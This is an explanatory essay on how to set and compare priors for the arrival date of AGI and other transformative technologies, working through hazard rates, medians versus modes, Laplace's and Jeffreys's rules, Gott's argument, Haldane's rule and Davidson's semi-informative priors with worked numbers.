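# Priors for the arrival date of transformative technology, and how to compare precise and broad forecasts

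## What a forecast of an arrival date says

A transformative technology is one that would change the economy and daily life about as much as the steam engine or electricity did. The one whose arrival people currently argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the mental work that people do. The arrival date is the date on which the event being forecast first happens. Nobody knows it beforehand, so a forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates.

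Forecasting the arrival of a transformative technology is harder than forecasting the weather for two reasons. First, a weather forecaster can count past storms, but a technology that has never arrived has no past arrivals to count, so the forecaster must choose starting probabilities, called a prior, on some other basis. Second, people make different kinds of forecasts, which are hard to compare. One person names a year, another gives even odds by mid-century, a third says "probably soon" about an event that nobody has defined, and all three may think they are disagreeing with one another.

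### One forecast, several numbers

The table below holds a complete forecast for an invented technology. Its author has given a probability to each of the next ten years and has left 20% for the possibility that the technology never comes. (A real forecast would tail off slowly and not stop dead after year 10. The short table keeps the arithmetic in view.)

| Year | Arrives during the year | Has arrived by the year's end | Has not arrived by the year's end | Hazard rate |
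|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 85% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 70% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 12% | 42% | 58% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 52% | 48% | 17.2% |
| 6 | 8% | 60% | 40% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 7% | 67% | 33% | 17.5% |
| 8 | 5% | 72% | 28% | 15.2% |
| 9 | 4% | 76% | 24% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 80% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Never | 20% | | | |

The "arrives during the year" column, together with the 20% for never, is the probability distribution. In continuous time, a smooth curve called the density replaces the yearly figures, and the area under it between two dates is the probability of arrival between them. The running total of the yearly figures is the cumulative curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the arrival date. S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that the technology has not arrived by time t.

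S(t) is called the survival function because the mathematics was developed to study deaths and machine failures. The term "hazard rate" has the same origin. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, describes the hazard rate as the event rate at a given moment for someone who has not yet had the event. In the table, the hazard rate for a year is that year's probability divided by the probability that the technology had not arrived when the year began. For year 3, it is 15/85, or 17.6%.

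Between year 3 and year 7 the yearly probability drops from 15% to 7%, while the hazard rate barely changes (17.6% and 17.5%). Year 7 gets a small share mainly because the technology has probably arrived by then, not because the forecaster expects progress to slow down. If it hasn't arrived when year 7 begins, its chance of arriving that year is about the same as the chance for year 3 was when year 3 began. Clark and colleagues point out that survival and hazard carry the same information, so each can be calculated from the other. For example, multiplying the yearly chances of no arrival, 0.95 × 0.895 × 0.824, gives the 70% survival probability in the row for year 3. In continuous time the rule is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t.

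Most people want a single number from a forecast. The mode is the most likely year, here year 3. The median is the point at which the cumulative curve reaches one half, here during year 5. Other percentiles work the same way, with the 30th at the end of year 3 and the 80th at the end of year 10. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability, and it does not exist for this forecast.

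### The chance that it never comes

To see why, we can replace "never" with a very late year N and take the average. The ten ordinary years contribute 3.81 and the late year contributes 0.2 × N. If N is 100, the mean is about 24 years. If N is 1,000 it is about 204, and if N is a million it is about 200,000. The mean grows without limit as N increases, and a smaller chance of "never" would only slow the growth. There is therefore no mean year to report, whether we call the mean infinite or call it undefined because "never" is not a date.

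The median is year 5 throughout because it depends only on when the cumulative curve reaches 50%, and moving the last 20% from year 100 to year one million doesn't change that date. But the curve can't rise above one minus the probability that the technology never arrives, so a forecast that puts more than half of its probability on never has no median arrival date. Higher percentiles disappear at lower probabilities of never. This forecast has no 90th percentile because it puts more than 10% on never.

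Published forecasts sometimes have a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, summarised an older forecast of transformative AI, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, both as probabilities by date (8% by 2030, 47% by 2050, 78% by 2100) and as percentiles. The 10% point is 2031 and the median is 2052, but the 90% point is given only as "later than 2100". The summary does not show how much of the remaining 22% is late arrival and how much is no arrival. In cancer trials, the same problem can make even the median impossible to compute. *Assessment of Median and Mean Survival Time in Cancer Clinical Trials* found 113 trials whose median survival times could not be computed, probably because fewer than half of the patients in at least one arm had had the event being measured.

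There are two common repairs for the mean. A conditional mean averages only over the cases in which the technology arrives, which here gives 3.81/0.8, or about 4.8 years. However, it hides the probability of never, which caused the problem in the first place. A forecaster who put 60% on never, and split the other 40% over the ten years in the same proportions, would report the same 4.8. A restricted mean instead treats every case in which the technology has not arrived by a fixed cut-off as an arrival at the cut-off. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* (Yin, Zhang and Jin, 2020) used it for a trial that measured time to improvement, in which patients who died would never improve. Over 28 days, the restricted mean time to improvement was 17.2 days with the drug and 18.9 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The invented forecast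 has a restricted mean of 5.8 years with a cut-off at year 10 and 7.8 years with a cut-off at year 20, so the number means little unless the cut-off is reported with it.

"Never" can also mean either that a technology cannot be built or that something will stop people from building it. Medical statisticians make an assumption like the first when they fit cure models, which treat some patients as immune and set their event time to infinity. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, argue that in medicine it is usually better to ask what happens to the patient instead. They studied 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model suggested that patients over 30 were, if anything, slightly more likely to be cured. When they treated death as a separate event, they found that the older patients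 were dying before they could relapse. For a technology, the equivalent of death would be an event such as a permanent ban or a war that ends the research. A forecast of "20% never" is more useful if the forecaster divides the 20% between impossibility and interruption.

A long quiet stretch also does not show that the event will never come. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 subjects who would all eventually have the event, but with a hazard that periodically fell close to zero. When they ended observation during a lull, the standard tests wrongly supported the existence of a permanently immune group, which the fitted model estimated at about 55% of subjects. When they extended observation to the next lull, the estimate fell to about 25%.

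### What a "two-year timeline" might mean

People leave out most of this detail in conversation. In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Koby Lewis (2026) asks what people mean by a two-year timeline. Lewis first guessed the mean, but it has no finite value for anyone who gives any chance to AGI never being developed. The other options are the mean conditional on AGI being developed, the median or some other percentile. Lewis thinks most people mean the median, since forecasting sites and surveys that specify their measure generally use it, but allows that some speakers have no particular measure in mind. One commenter on the post usually thinks in terms of the mode, which tends to make timelines sound shorter.

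Someone with the invented forecast could honestly claim a timeline of three years (the mode), five years (the median) or, after setting aside the chance of never, a little under five years (the conditional mean). Arrival becomes 80% likely at ten years. Lewis advises forecasters to name the measure occasionally, and to mention the chance of never when it is not negligible. That seems right, and it adds only one clause.

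Mixing up the measures has already produced wrong news. The AI Futures Project is a group that forecasts AI progress and published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. When it released a new model some months later, several newspapers reported how far its dates had slipped. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared an old mode with figures of another kind from the new forecasts. Comparing medians for AGI gives a smaller and clearer change. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. (The group has updated its views again since, so these numbers only illustrate the point.)

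One of the figures in that confusion was the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. AI Futures Project warns that this date can differ significantly from the median arrival date, though the two sound alike. Suppose, for example, that a technology needs two successive stages, and each independently takes one year with probability 0.6 and ten years with probability 0.4. The median for each stage is one year, so the median inputs give a total of two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year, and the median total is eleven years.

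### Three things that "vague" can mean

People often complain that forecasts of AGI are vague, or defend them for being so. The word covers at least three separate things.

"Vague" may refer to a wide window, the range of dates within which the forecast places the event. "Between year 2 and year 7" is wide, but its limits are clear, and anyone can check it once the date is known. Philosophers would call it general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that "vague" has an everyday sense of this kind, and that a more specific claim is less likely to be true. The invented forecast gives 37% to years 3 to 5 and 62% to years 2 to 7. Both figures come from the same beliefs, so the width of a stated window need not reveal how uncertain the forecaster is. The spread of the whole distribution does. A precise forecast puts most of its probability on a narrow range of dates, and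 a broad forecast spreads it over many.

The event may also be loosely defined. Its definition is then vague in the philosophers' strict sense, meaning that it has borderline cases. If a machine does nearly all office work well but cannot run a project for a year, reasonable people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and no further testing of the machine will settle it. A forecast of "AGI in March of year 4" may therefore be impossible to check, even though it names a single month. The words that describe dates can be loose too. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years. Its own example of long timelines today is a median about 20 years away.

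Lastly, a forecaster may give a range of probabilities instead of a single one, such as "somewhere between 30% and 70%" for arrival by the end of year 5. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. The event and the dates may both be precisely defined, with only the degree of belief left open. A range of probabilities is easy to confuse with a wide window, which is a range of dates. The forecast in the table is fairly broad, but it gives a definite probability, 52%, for arrival by the end of year 5.

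### How waiting changes a forecast

A forecast also has to change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds on a hypothesis after the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the rival hypothesis is true.

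Suppose five years pass and the hypothetical technology has not arrived. The prior probability that it never will was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Five years without it were certain if it is never coming, and had a probability of 28/80, or 35%, if it is coming at some point, since 28 of the 80 percentage points for eventual arrival lie after year 5. The Bayes factor is 1/0.35, or about 2.9, which raises the odds of never to about 0.71 to 1, a posterior probability of 42%. The table gives the same answer more directly, since "never" has 20 of the remaining 48 percentage points.

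Five years without an arrival have also pushed the forecast's median back by four years, from year 5 to the end of year 9. After two more years with no arrival, the probability that the technology never arrives would be 20/33, or 61%, so the forecast would no longer have a median date.

A second forecaster might start with only 2% on never and the same relative chances for the ten years. The Bayes factor is again 2.9, but this forecaster's probability of never rises to only about 5.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that people with different priors can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence. These two forecasters agree on how strongly the five years favor never, so the whole gap between 42% and 5.5% comes from their priors.

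## Uninformative priors for an event that has never happened

The gap between 42% and 5.5% came entirely from two people's opinions about "never". Mathematicians have proposed several rules for producing a prior without anybody's opinion, and the results are called uninformative priors. But the rules give different priors, and when the event has never happened, waiting longer does little to reduce the differences.

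One case will do for comparing them. Researchers have worked on a technology for 70 years without success, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about it wants the chance that it arrives within the next 10. (For AI, 70 years means counting from 1956, which is one possible starting date among several.)

### Even-handed about what?

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. It works for a die because everyone agrees what the possibilities are, but people can list the possibilities for an arrival date in different ways.

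The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how the forecaster describes the same ignorance. Suppose the forecaster is sure only that a wait will last between 1 and 1,000 years. If every year gets an equal share of the probability, the chance of a wait of ten years or less is 0.9%. If the probability is spread evenly over the logarithm of the wait, so that each tenfold range gets an equal share, the chance is 33%. The forecaster could also spread the probability evenly over the arrival rate, from one per thousand years to one per year. There is then about a 90% chance that the rate is at least 0.1 a year, which means an average wait of ten years or less.

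*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), a history of mathematical treatments of induction, collects older objections of this kind. John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic a probability of one half. Johannes von Kries and others adopted a stricter principle, under which possibilities are equally probable only if we have some knowledge about them that bears on each equally. Zabell concludes that possibilities are equally probable when we judge them to be, so the equality comes from the forecaster. That seems right for arrival dates, because spreading probability evenly over powers of ten rather than over years is already a judgement about how long technologies take.

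### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace was even-handed about the chance of success on each trial. Call that chance p. Laplace assumed that p is the same on every trial, that the trials are independent, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, work through the general calculation, and for an unbroken run of failures it is short:

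- For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n.
- Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1).
- In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1).
- Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that m more failures follow the n already seen.

After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), which is 1/(n + 2) for a single trial. If each year of research counts as a trial, 70 years without success give a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for next year and 10/81, or 12.3%, for the next ten years.

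Laplace's example was the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again tomorrow. People have made fun of this ever since, but as Zabell points out, they usually leave out the next sentence, in which Laplace added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule was for people who know only the past results. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, described the probabilities from such rules as minimums that other knowledge may raise.

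A forecaster of technology always has other knowledge, some of which conflicts with the assumption that p stays the same. Rathmanner and Hutter repeat an old counterexample in which the rule gives a 10-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The rule fails here because years of life are not identical trials. Years of research may not be either, since each builds on earlier ones and budgets change. Seventy failures are good evidence of a low p only if the seventieth year had about the same chance of success as the first. If the chance was negligible until recently, most of the 70 failures are very weak evidence about next year.

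### How finely to cut up time

Laplace's rule also requires a number of trials, but time has no natural division into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with an invented region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Two seismologists estimate the chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Ada treats the past decade as one failed trial and gets 1/3. Byron treats it as ten failed trials, one per year, and gets 10/21, or 48%. With N trials per decade, the answer is N/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as the trials get shorter.

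Ada and Byron have seen the same seismograph record, so their forecasts must differ because of their priors. Before any observations, Ada gave a decade without an earthquake a probability of 1/2. Byron gave that probability to a single year without one, which works out to 1/11 for the decade. With months as trials, it would be 1/121. Shorter trials therefore build in a stronger expectation that the event will happen early, although the forecaster is supposedly just as ignorant.

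The choice of trial length matters less after a long wait. After 70 years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next ten years is 11.1% if each trial is a decade, 12.3% if it is a year, and 12.5% if it is a month. The choice matters much more near the start, and as trials get ever shorter, the prior probability that the event happens almost immediately approaches 100%.

Sevilla and Erdil accept the limit as a way to get rid of the arbitrary unit. Write T for the time already spent without an arrival (in the previous section it stood for the arrival date) and t for the further time in question. If we cut T into n trials and t into m trials of the same length, and then make the trials shorter and shorter, the 1 in m/(n + m + 1) stops mattering and the rule becomes

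chance of arrival within t = t/(T + t).

Under the time-invariant Laplace's rule, an event that has not happened in time T has a probability of t/(T + t) of happening in the next t. If it has not happened in 70 years, the probability that it happens in the next 10 is 10/80, or 12.5%. The probability depends only on the ratio of t to T, so it is the same whether time is measured in years, days or seconds. The median further wait equals the time already waited, which here is 70 years.

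Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when T is much smaller than t, and it is easy to see why. After one year of research the rule would have given a 91% chance of success within the next ten, and after ten years a chance of 50%. They also say that it will be too aggressive whenever there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. (Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors deal with this by choosing a first-trial probability from other evidence.)

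### One formula and a choice of exponent

The same rule comes out of a calculation that never mentions trials. Suppose arrivals would come at a constant but unknown average rate λ per year. The chance of none in T years is then e^(−λT). Let the prior density for λ be proportional to λ^(v−1), where v is a number still to be chosen. After T years without an arrival the density is proportional to λ^(v−1)e^(−λT), and averaging the chance of a further quiet period over it gives

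chance of arrival within t = 1 − (T/(T + t))^v.

Setting v = 1 makes the prior for the rate uniform from zero upwards and gives Sevilla and Erdil's rule. We can read v as a number of virtual successes, because the forecast is the same as if the forecaster had started out completely ignorant of the scale of the rate and then seen v arrivals in zero time. When t is short compared with T, the chance is roughly v × t/T, so halving v almost halves the forecast.

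#### Jeffreys's choice

Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that would not depend on how the forecaster describes the problem. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) gives the example of one astronomer who asks about the rate of meteors and another who asks about the average time between them. Their priors should be compatible. A uniform prior fails this test because a prior that is uniform over the rate is not uniform over the average wait. Jeffreys instead made the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much the data is expected to reveal about the quantity. When an observer counts arrivals over a fixed period, this gives a density proportional to 1/√λ, which is v = 1/2. The chance for the next ten years is then 1 − √(70/80), or 6.5%, and the median further wait is 210 years.

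Statisticians have also compared how the two priors perform in repeated use. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) reports that intervals from the 1/√λ (Jeffreys) prior contain the true rate reasonably often, which some investigators may take as support for it. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) found that the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave similar intervals in an example with a known background of five events, though the Jeffreys intervals were somewhat closer to zero. The choice of prior matters more for an unprecedented technology. With no background and no events, the Jeffreys prior's lean towards zero lowers the probability from 12.5% to 6.5%.

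Jeffreys's recipe also depends somewhat on how the situation is described. If the observer plans to wait until the first arrival, the Fisher information for λ is proportional to 1/λ², so the recipe gives 1/λ instead of 1/√λ. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) mentions a related defence of 1/λ, based on the fact that λ sets the scale of waiting times. A forecaster of AGI could reasonably describe the situation as either 70 years of watching or waiting for the first arrival, so the recipe does not determine a single value of v.

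#### No virtual successes

A prior proportional to 1/λ corresponds to v = 0 and is called scale-invariant. Some physicists also call it the Jeffreys prior, which causes confusion. It gives the same probability to each tenfold range of the rate. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* offers it as a rough description of what physicists believe when they search for proton decay or gravitational waves. They may be indifferent over several orders of magnitude of the rate, although nobody thinks the rate is uniformly distributed between zero and infinity.

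Sevilla and Erdil also start from this prior. They require the prior to stay the same when the time units change, and 1/λ is the only density that meets this requirement exactly. However, the requirement is stricter than necessary for forecasting. The densities in this family are all improper, meaning that they integrate to infinity instead of one, so multiplying one of them by a constant doesn't change any forecast. If we allow a change of units to multiply the density by a constant, every value of v meets the requirement, which is why the general formula depends on t and T only through their ratio.

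The prior with v = 0 is unusable before the first arrival, because its formula gives the probability of an arrival as 1 − 1, or zero, for any period, however long. It puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, and 70 years without an arrival cannot rule out any of them. A single arrival would rule them out, which is why the same prior works well for earthquakes. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* notes that Jeffreys himself overlooked this problem, and defends 1/√λ because it always gives an answer.

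An obvious fix is to exclude the lowest rates. *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes* tries this for gravitational wave bursts with two different lower limits, and the choice of limit affects the results more with zero or one observed event than with five. The limit also matters in the 70-year case. If the lowest rate allowed is one arrival per thousand years, the chance of an arrival in the next ten years is 5.8%, but if it is one per million years, the chance is 1.5%.

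Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one virtual success. They support the choice with the limit of Laplace's rule and a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, which gives more prior probability to sequences that short computer programs can generate. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then print ones forever. Encoding k in binary gives it a prior of roughly 1/k², which leads to t/(T + t) again after a long run of zeros. The argument depends on a one eventually appearing, so it cannot help a forecaster who doubts that the technology is possible.

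The choice of prior matters much less when there are past arrivals to count. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the probability of a Chilean earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within seven and a half years. Using three past earthquakes, they get 62% with the scale-invariant prior and 76% with Laplace's rule. Using fourteen, they get 56% and about 60%. AGI has no past arrivals, so the choice between v = 1 and v = 1/2 matters just as much however long the wait becomes.

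### Gott's argument from a random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the v = 1 formula by another route. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that because the timing of his trip wasn't special, he had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall's remaining life would be between a third of its current age and three times its current age. So he gave a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

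Gott's rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least Y times as long again as it has lasted so far. We can apply this to the wait for a technology, which ends when the technology arrives. If the wait has lasted T years, setting Y = t/T gives a probability of t/(T + t) that the technology arrives within the next t years, which matches the time-invariant rule. After a wait of 70 years, Gott's usual 95% interval for the time remaining is 1.8 to 2,730 years.

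The physicist Carlton Caves has argued twice that the derivation is wrong. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives cases in which the rule plainly fails. For example, the rule gives a woman at her 50th birthday party a one-third chance of living past 150. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, describes offering to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old. Caves offered two-to-one odds and would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age at the time of the bet. All six dogs had died by 2008, but Gott had declined the bets, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample.

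Caves accepts that if you come upon something in progress without knowing when it began or when it will end, you are equally likely to be at any point in its life. But you cannot use that to predict when it will end, because you don't know its age. Once you know the age, your forecast should come from your prior for the total duration, after ruling out durations shorter than that age.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that the total wait is either 80 years or 800, and thinks both equally likely. If 70 years pass without an arrival, both remain equally likely, since either wait would have lasted this long, and the chance of arrival by year 80 is 50%. Assuming that we are observing at a random moment leaves that chance unchanged, because two factors cancel. If we take it for granted that the wait is in progress, a random moment is ten times more likely to fall in the 70th year of an 80-year wait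 than of an 800-year one. But a random moment is also ten times more likely to fall inside an 800-year wait. The argument leaves out the second factor and so puts the chance of the short wait at 91%. In a letter to *Nature* criticising Gott's rule, P. Buch set out a Bayesian analysis that also left out this factor, and Gott went on to endorse the analysis.

In Caves's analysis, the prior that yields Gott's rule for a known age is a density proportional to 1/D², where D is the total duration. Anyone who uses the rule is therefore assuming that prior, which Caves allows only where there is no identifiable time scale. Caves's analysis also weakens one argument for the virtual success. Sevilla and Erdil note that adding a virtual success has the same effect as updating on the assumption that an observer is equally likely to look at any time. Caves rejects that update when it starts from the scale-invariant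 prior. The v = 1 rule can still be chosen as a prior, but the assumption about when the observer looks then gives it no extra support.

Caves's baseball example is closer to a forecast of arrival. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them about a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that every club has the same chance each year gives 26%. They won in 2005. One win doesn't show which figure was better, but the higher one took into account how many clubs there are.

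#### The crowd near the end

One can also accept Gott's method but object that people do not make forecasts at random moments in a wait. More people take an interest as a technology begins to look feasible, so the typical forecaster may live near the end of the wait. On this view, Gott's tourist is a poor model for someone asking about AGI now.

The size of the effect depends on how the number of people asking the question grows. Suppose it rises in proportion to the time since research began. Then only a quarter of the people who will ever ask do so in the first half of the wait, and Gott's reasoning gives 1 − (T/(T + t))², the general formula with v = 2. The chance that the event happens in the next ten years rises from 12.5% to 23.4%. If the number of people asking doubles every ten years instead, about half of those who ask during a long wait do so in its last decade, and the chance is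 50%.

These figures show how much Gott's answer depends on the assumption that the forecaster is asking at a random moment, but they are not better forecasts. In the earlier example, the wait is either 80 or 800 years. If equally many people would be asking in year 70 in either case, the number of people asking is not evidence about which wait is the true one. If more people would be asking when arrival is ten years off, that number is ordinary evidence with its own Bayes factor. To estimate that Bayes factor, a forecaster would have to know how often technologies attracted many such people and then failed to arrive for a long time.

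### Giving weight to "never"

Under Laplace's rule, and for every v above zero, the chance of arrival approaches 100% as the period gets longer, so the probability that the technology never arrives is zero. This is because a continuous distribution over p puts no probability on exactly p = 0. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reconstructs and corrects. Haldane was concerned with general laws that have held in every case so far. Applied to a technology, his idea puts half of the prior on "success is impossible" and half on Laplace's uniform prior for p. A run of n failures is certain if success is impossible and has probability 1/(n + 1) under Laplace's prior, so the Bayes factor in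 favour of impossibility is n + 1. After those failures, the probability that success is impossible rises from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2)², compared with Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

If each year counts as a trial, the probability that the technology never arrives is 71/72, or 98.6%, after 70 failures. The probability that it arrives in the next ten years is the remaining 1/72 multiplied by the 12.3% from Laplace's rule, or about 0.17%.

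That is a very strong conclusion to draw from 70 years without AGI, and it depends on two choices. One is the 50% starting probability on "never". A forecaster who started with 10% on "never" would now have 89% on it, and would give AGI a 1.4% chance of arriving in the next ten years. If the forecaster had started with 1%, those figures would be 42% and 7.2%. Haldane's even split may suit a mathematical conjecture that has survived an enormous number of checks, which is the example Wagenmakers and colleagues use, but few people would start with even odds that AGI is impossible.

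The other is the length of a trial, to which Haldane's rule is much more sensitive than Laplace's. It gives a 1.2% chance of success in the next ten years if each trial is a decade, but about 0.015% if each is a month. With shorter trials, Laplace's prior puts success earlier, so 70 years of failure are stronger evidence against it and raise the probability of "never" more. This happens because the only alternative to "never" was far too optimistic. An alternative that gave success a low chance in each year would have fit the failures better, and the probability of "never" would have risen less.

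Including "never" still seems right to me in principle, or at least hard to avoid, because giving it zero probability means being certain about something we don't know. But Haldane's version only accounts for the possibility that the event is impossible, not for the possibility that an interruption prevents it.

### Priors on the date itself

A forecaster can also assign probabilities directly to future dates, without using trials or rates. A uniform prior over the next 100 years gives a 10% chance of arrival in the next ten. A log-uniform prior over waits of 1 to 1,000 years gives equal probability to 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 years, and so a 33% chance of arrival in the next ten. The table compares these priors with the earlier rules. Its last column shows the result of updating each original prior on another 50 years without an arrival.

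| Prior | Arrival in the next 10 years | Median further wait | Arrival in the following 10 years, after 50 more years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rate (v = 1) | 12.5% | 70 years | 7.7% |
| Jeffreys (v = 1/2) | 6.5% | 210 years | 3.9% |
| Haldane, yearly trials | 0.17% | None | 0.06% |
| Uniform date, next 100 years | 10% | 50 years | 20% |
| Log-uniform further wait, 1 to 1,000 years | 33% | 32 years | 6.1% |

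The 12.5% and the 10% are close, but the hazard rates behind them move in opposite directions. In the general formula, the hazard rate is v/T. With v = 1, it falls from 1.4% a year now to 0.8% after 50 more years, and with v = 1/2 it is half as much. The model assumes that the underlying rate is constant, not that the technology gets harder. The forecaster's estimate of that rate falls because each year without the technology is further evidence that it is low.

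Under the uniform date prior, the hazard rate is 1% a year now, 2% after 50 years and 10% after 90. It rises because each year has the same probability while fewer years remain before the cut-off. The rate would rise in the same way for a technology nobody was working on, so the rise doesn't reflect research progress, although a belief that research is building towards success might also justify a rising rate. Under the log-uniform prior, arrival is impossible in the first year. The hazard rate then starts at about 14% a year, falls until roughly year 368 and rises from there until the cut-off at year 1,000.

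Neither date prior takes the 70 years into account. A forecaster who adopted one of them afresh every January would always report the same chance for the next decade, 10% or 33%. Counting the log-uniform wait from the start of research avoids this. With the same limits of 1 and 1,000 years, and with the first 70 years ruled out, the chance for the next ten years falls from 33% to 5.0%.

Most of the remaining variation in the forecast comes from the cut-offs. A uniform prior over the next 50 years gives the event a 20% chance of happening in the next ten, and one over the next 1,000 years gives it 1%. For the log-uniform prior counted from now, moving the far cut-off from 1,000 years to a million lowers the chance from 33% to 17%. Moving only the near cut-off, from a year to a month, raises it from 33% to 51%. A forecaster who uses either prior should say where the cut-offs came from, because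 changing them can change the forecast more than 70 years of failed research does.

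## Semi-informative priors

The uninformative priors leave out the widely known fact that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first few years. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021), published by Open Philanthropy, includes that knowledge in the prior without including any opinion about how people might build AGI.

Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. To settle which evidence counts, he imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Once a year, this person learns only how many AI researchers there are, how much computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

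The person in isolation has never heard of a chess program or a chatbot, so the answer is a starting point that anyone who does know about them should adjust.

### Why not 20%?

By the end of 2020, research had gone 64 years without success, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. Laplace's rule therefore gives this person a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, that the research will succeed by then.

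But the same rule gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 1957, the first year of research, and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten years. Jeffreys's prior gives 82% for the first ten years, which is hardly better. This early optimism still affects the forecast in 2020, because a lower starting probability would have led to a lower probability in 2020 too. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far. Davidson wants the prior to include a second reason, that the project looked hard before anyone started.

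### The formula

He keeps Laplace's assumption that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and replaces the uniform prior for p with a beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1, and each curve corresponds to an imaginary record of past results, with v virtual successes and w virtual failures. A forecast then needs four inputs:

- the first-trial probability f, which is the chance of success on the first trial and equals v/(v + w)
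- the number of virtual successes v, which fixes how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate
- the starting date, before which failures don't count
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year

Each real failure adds one to w. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore v/(v + w + n), which equals 1/(1/f + n/v).

With one virtual success this becomes 1/(1/f + n), so the chance that the next trial fails is (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f + n). To get the chance that the next m trials all fail, we multiply m fractions of this kind. The top of each one cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f − 1 + n + m). Subtracting from one gives

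chance of arrival within m trials = m/(1/f − 1 + n + m).

Davidson prefers a first-trial probability of 1/300, with each calendar year as one trial. After 64 failed trials and with 16 more to come, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting it to 1/300 is equivalent to applying Laplace's rule after 298 imaginary years of failure, so the 64 real years of failure lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364.

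Updating the calculation to the end of 2026 gives 70 failures and ten years left, so the chance by the end of 2036 is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. Nearly all of the fall from 4.2% comes from having six fewer years left. If we ignored the six extra failures and kept the chance per year at its 2020 level, the answer would be 2.7%.

The table applies the formula to several first-trial probabilities. The second column is often the easiest to have an opinion about.

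| First-trial probability | Arrival in the first 100 years of research | Arrival by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Arrival by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

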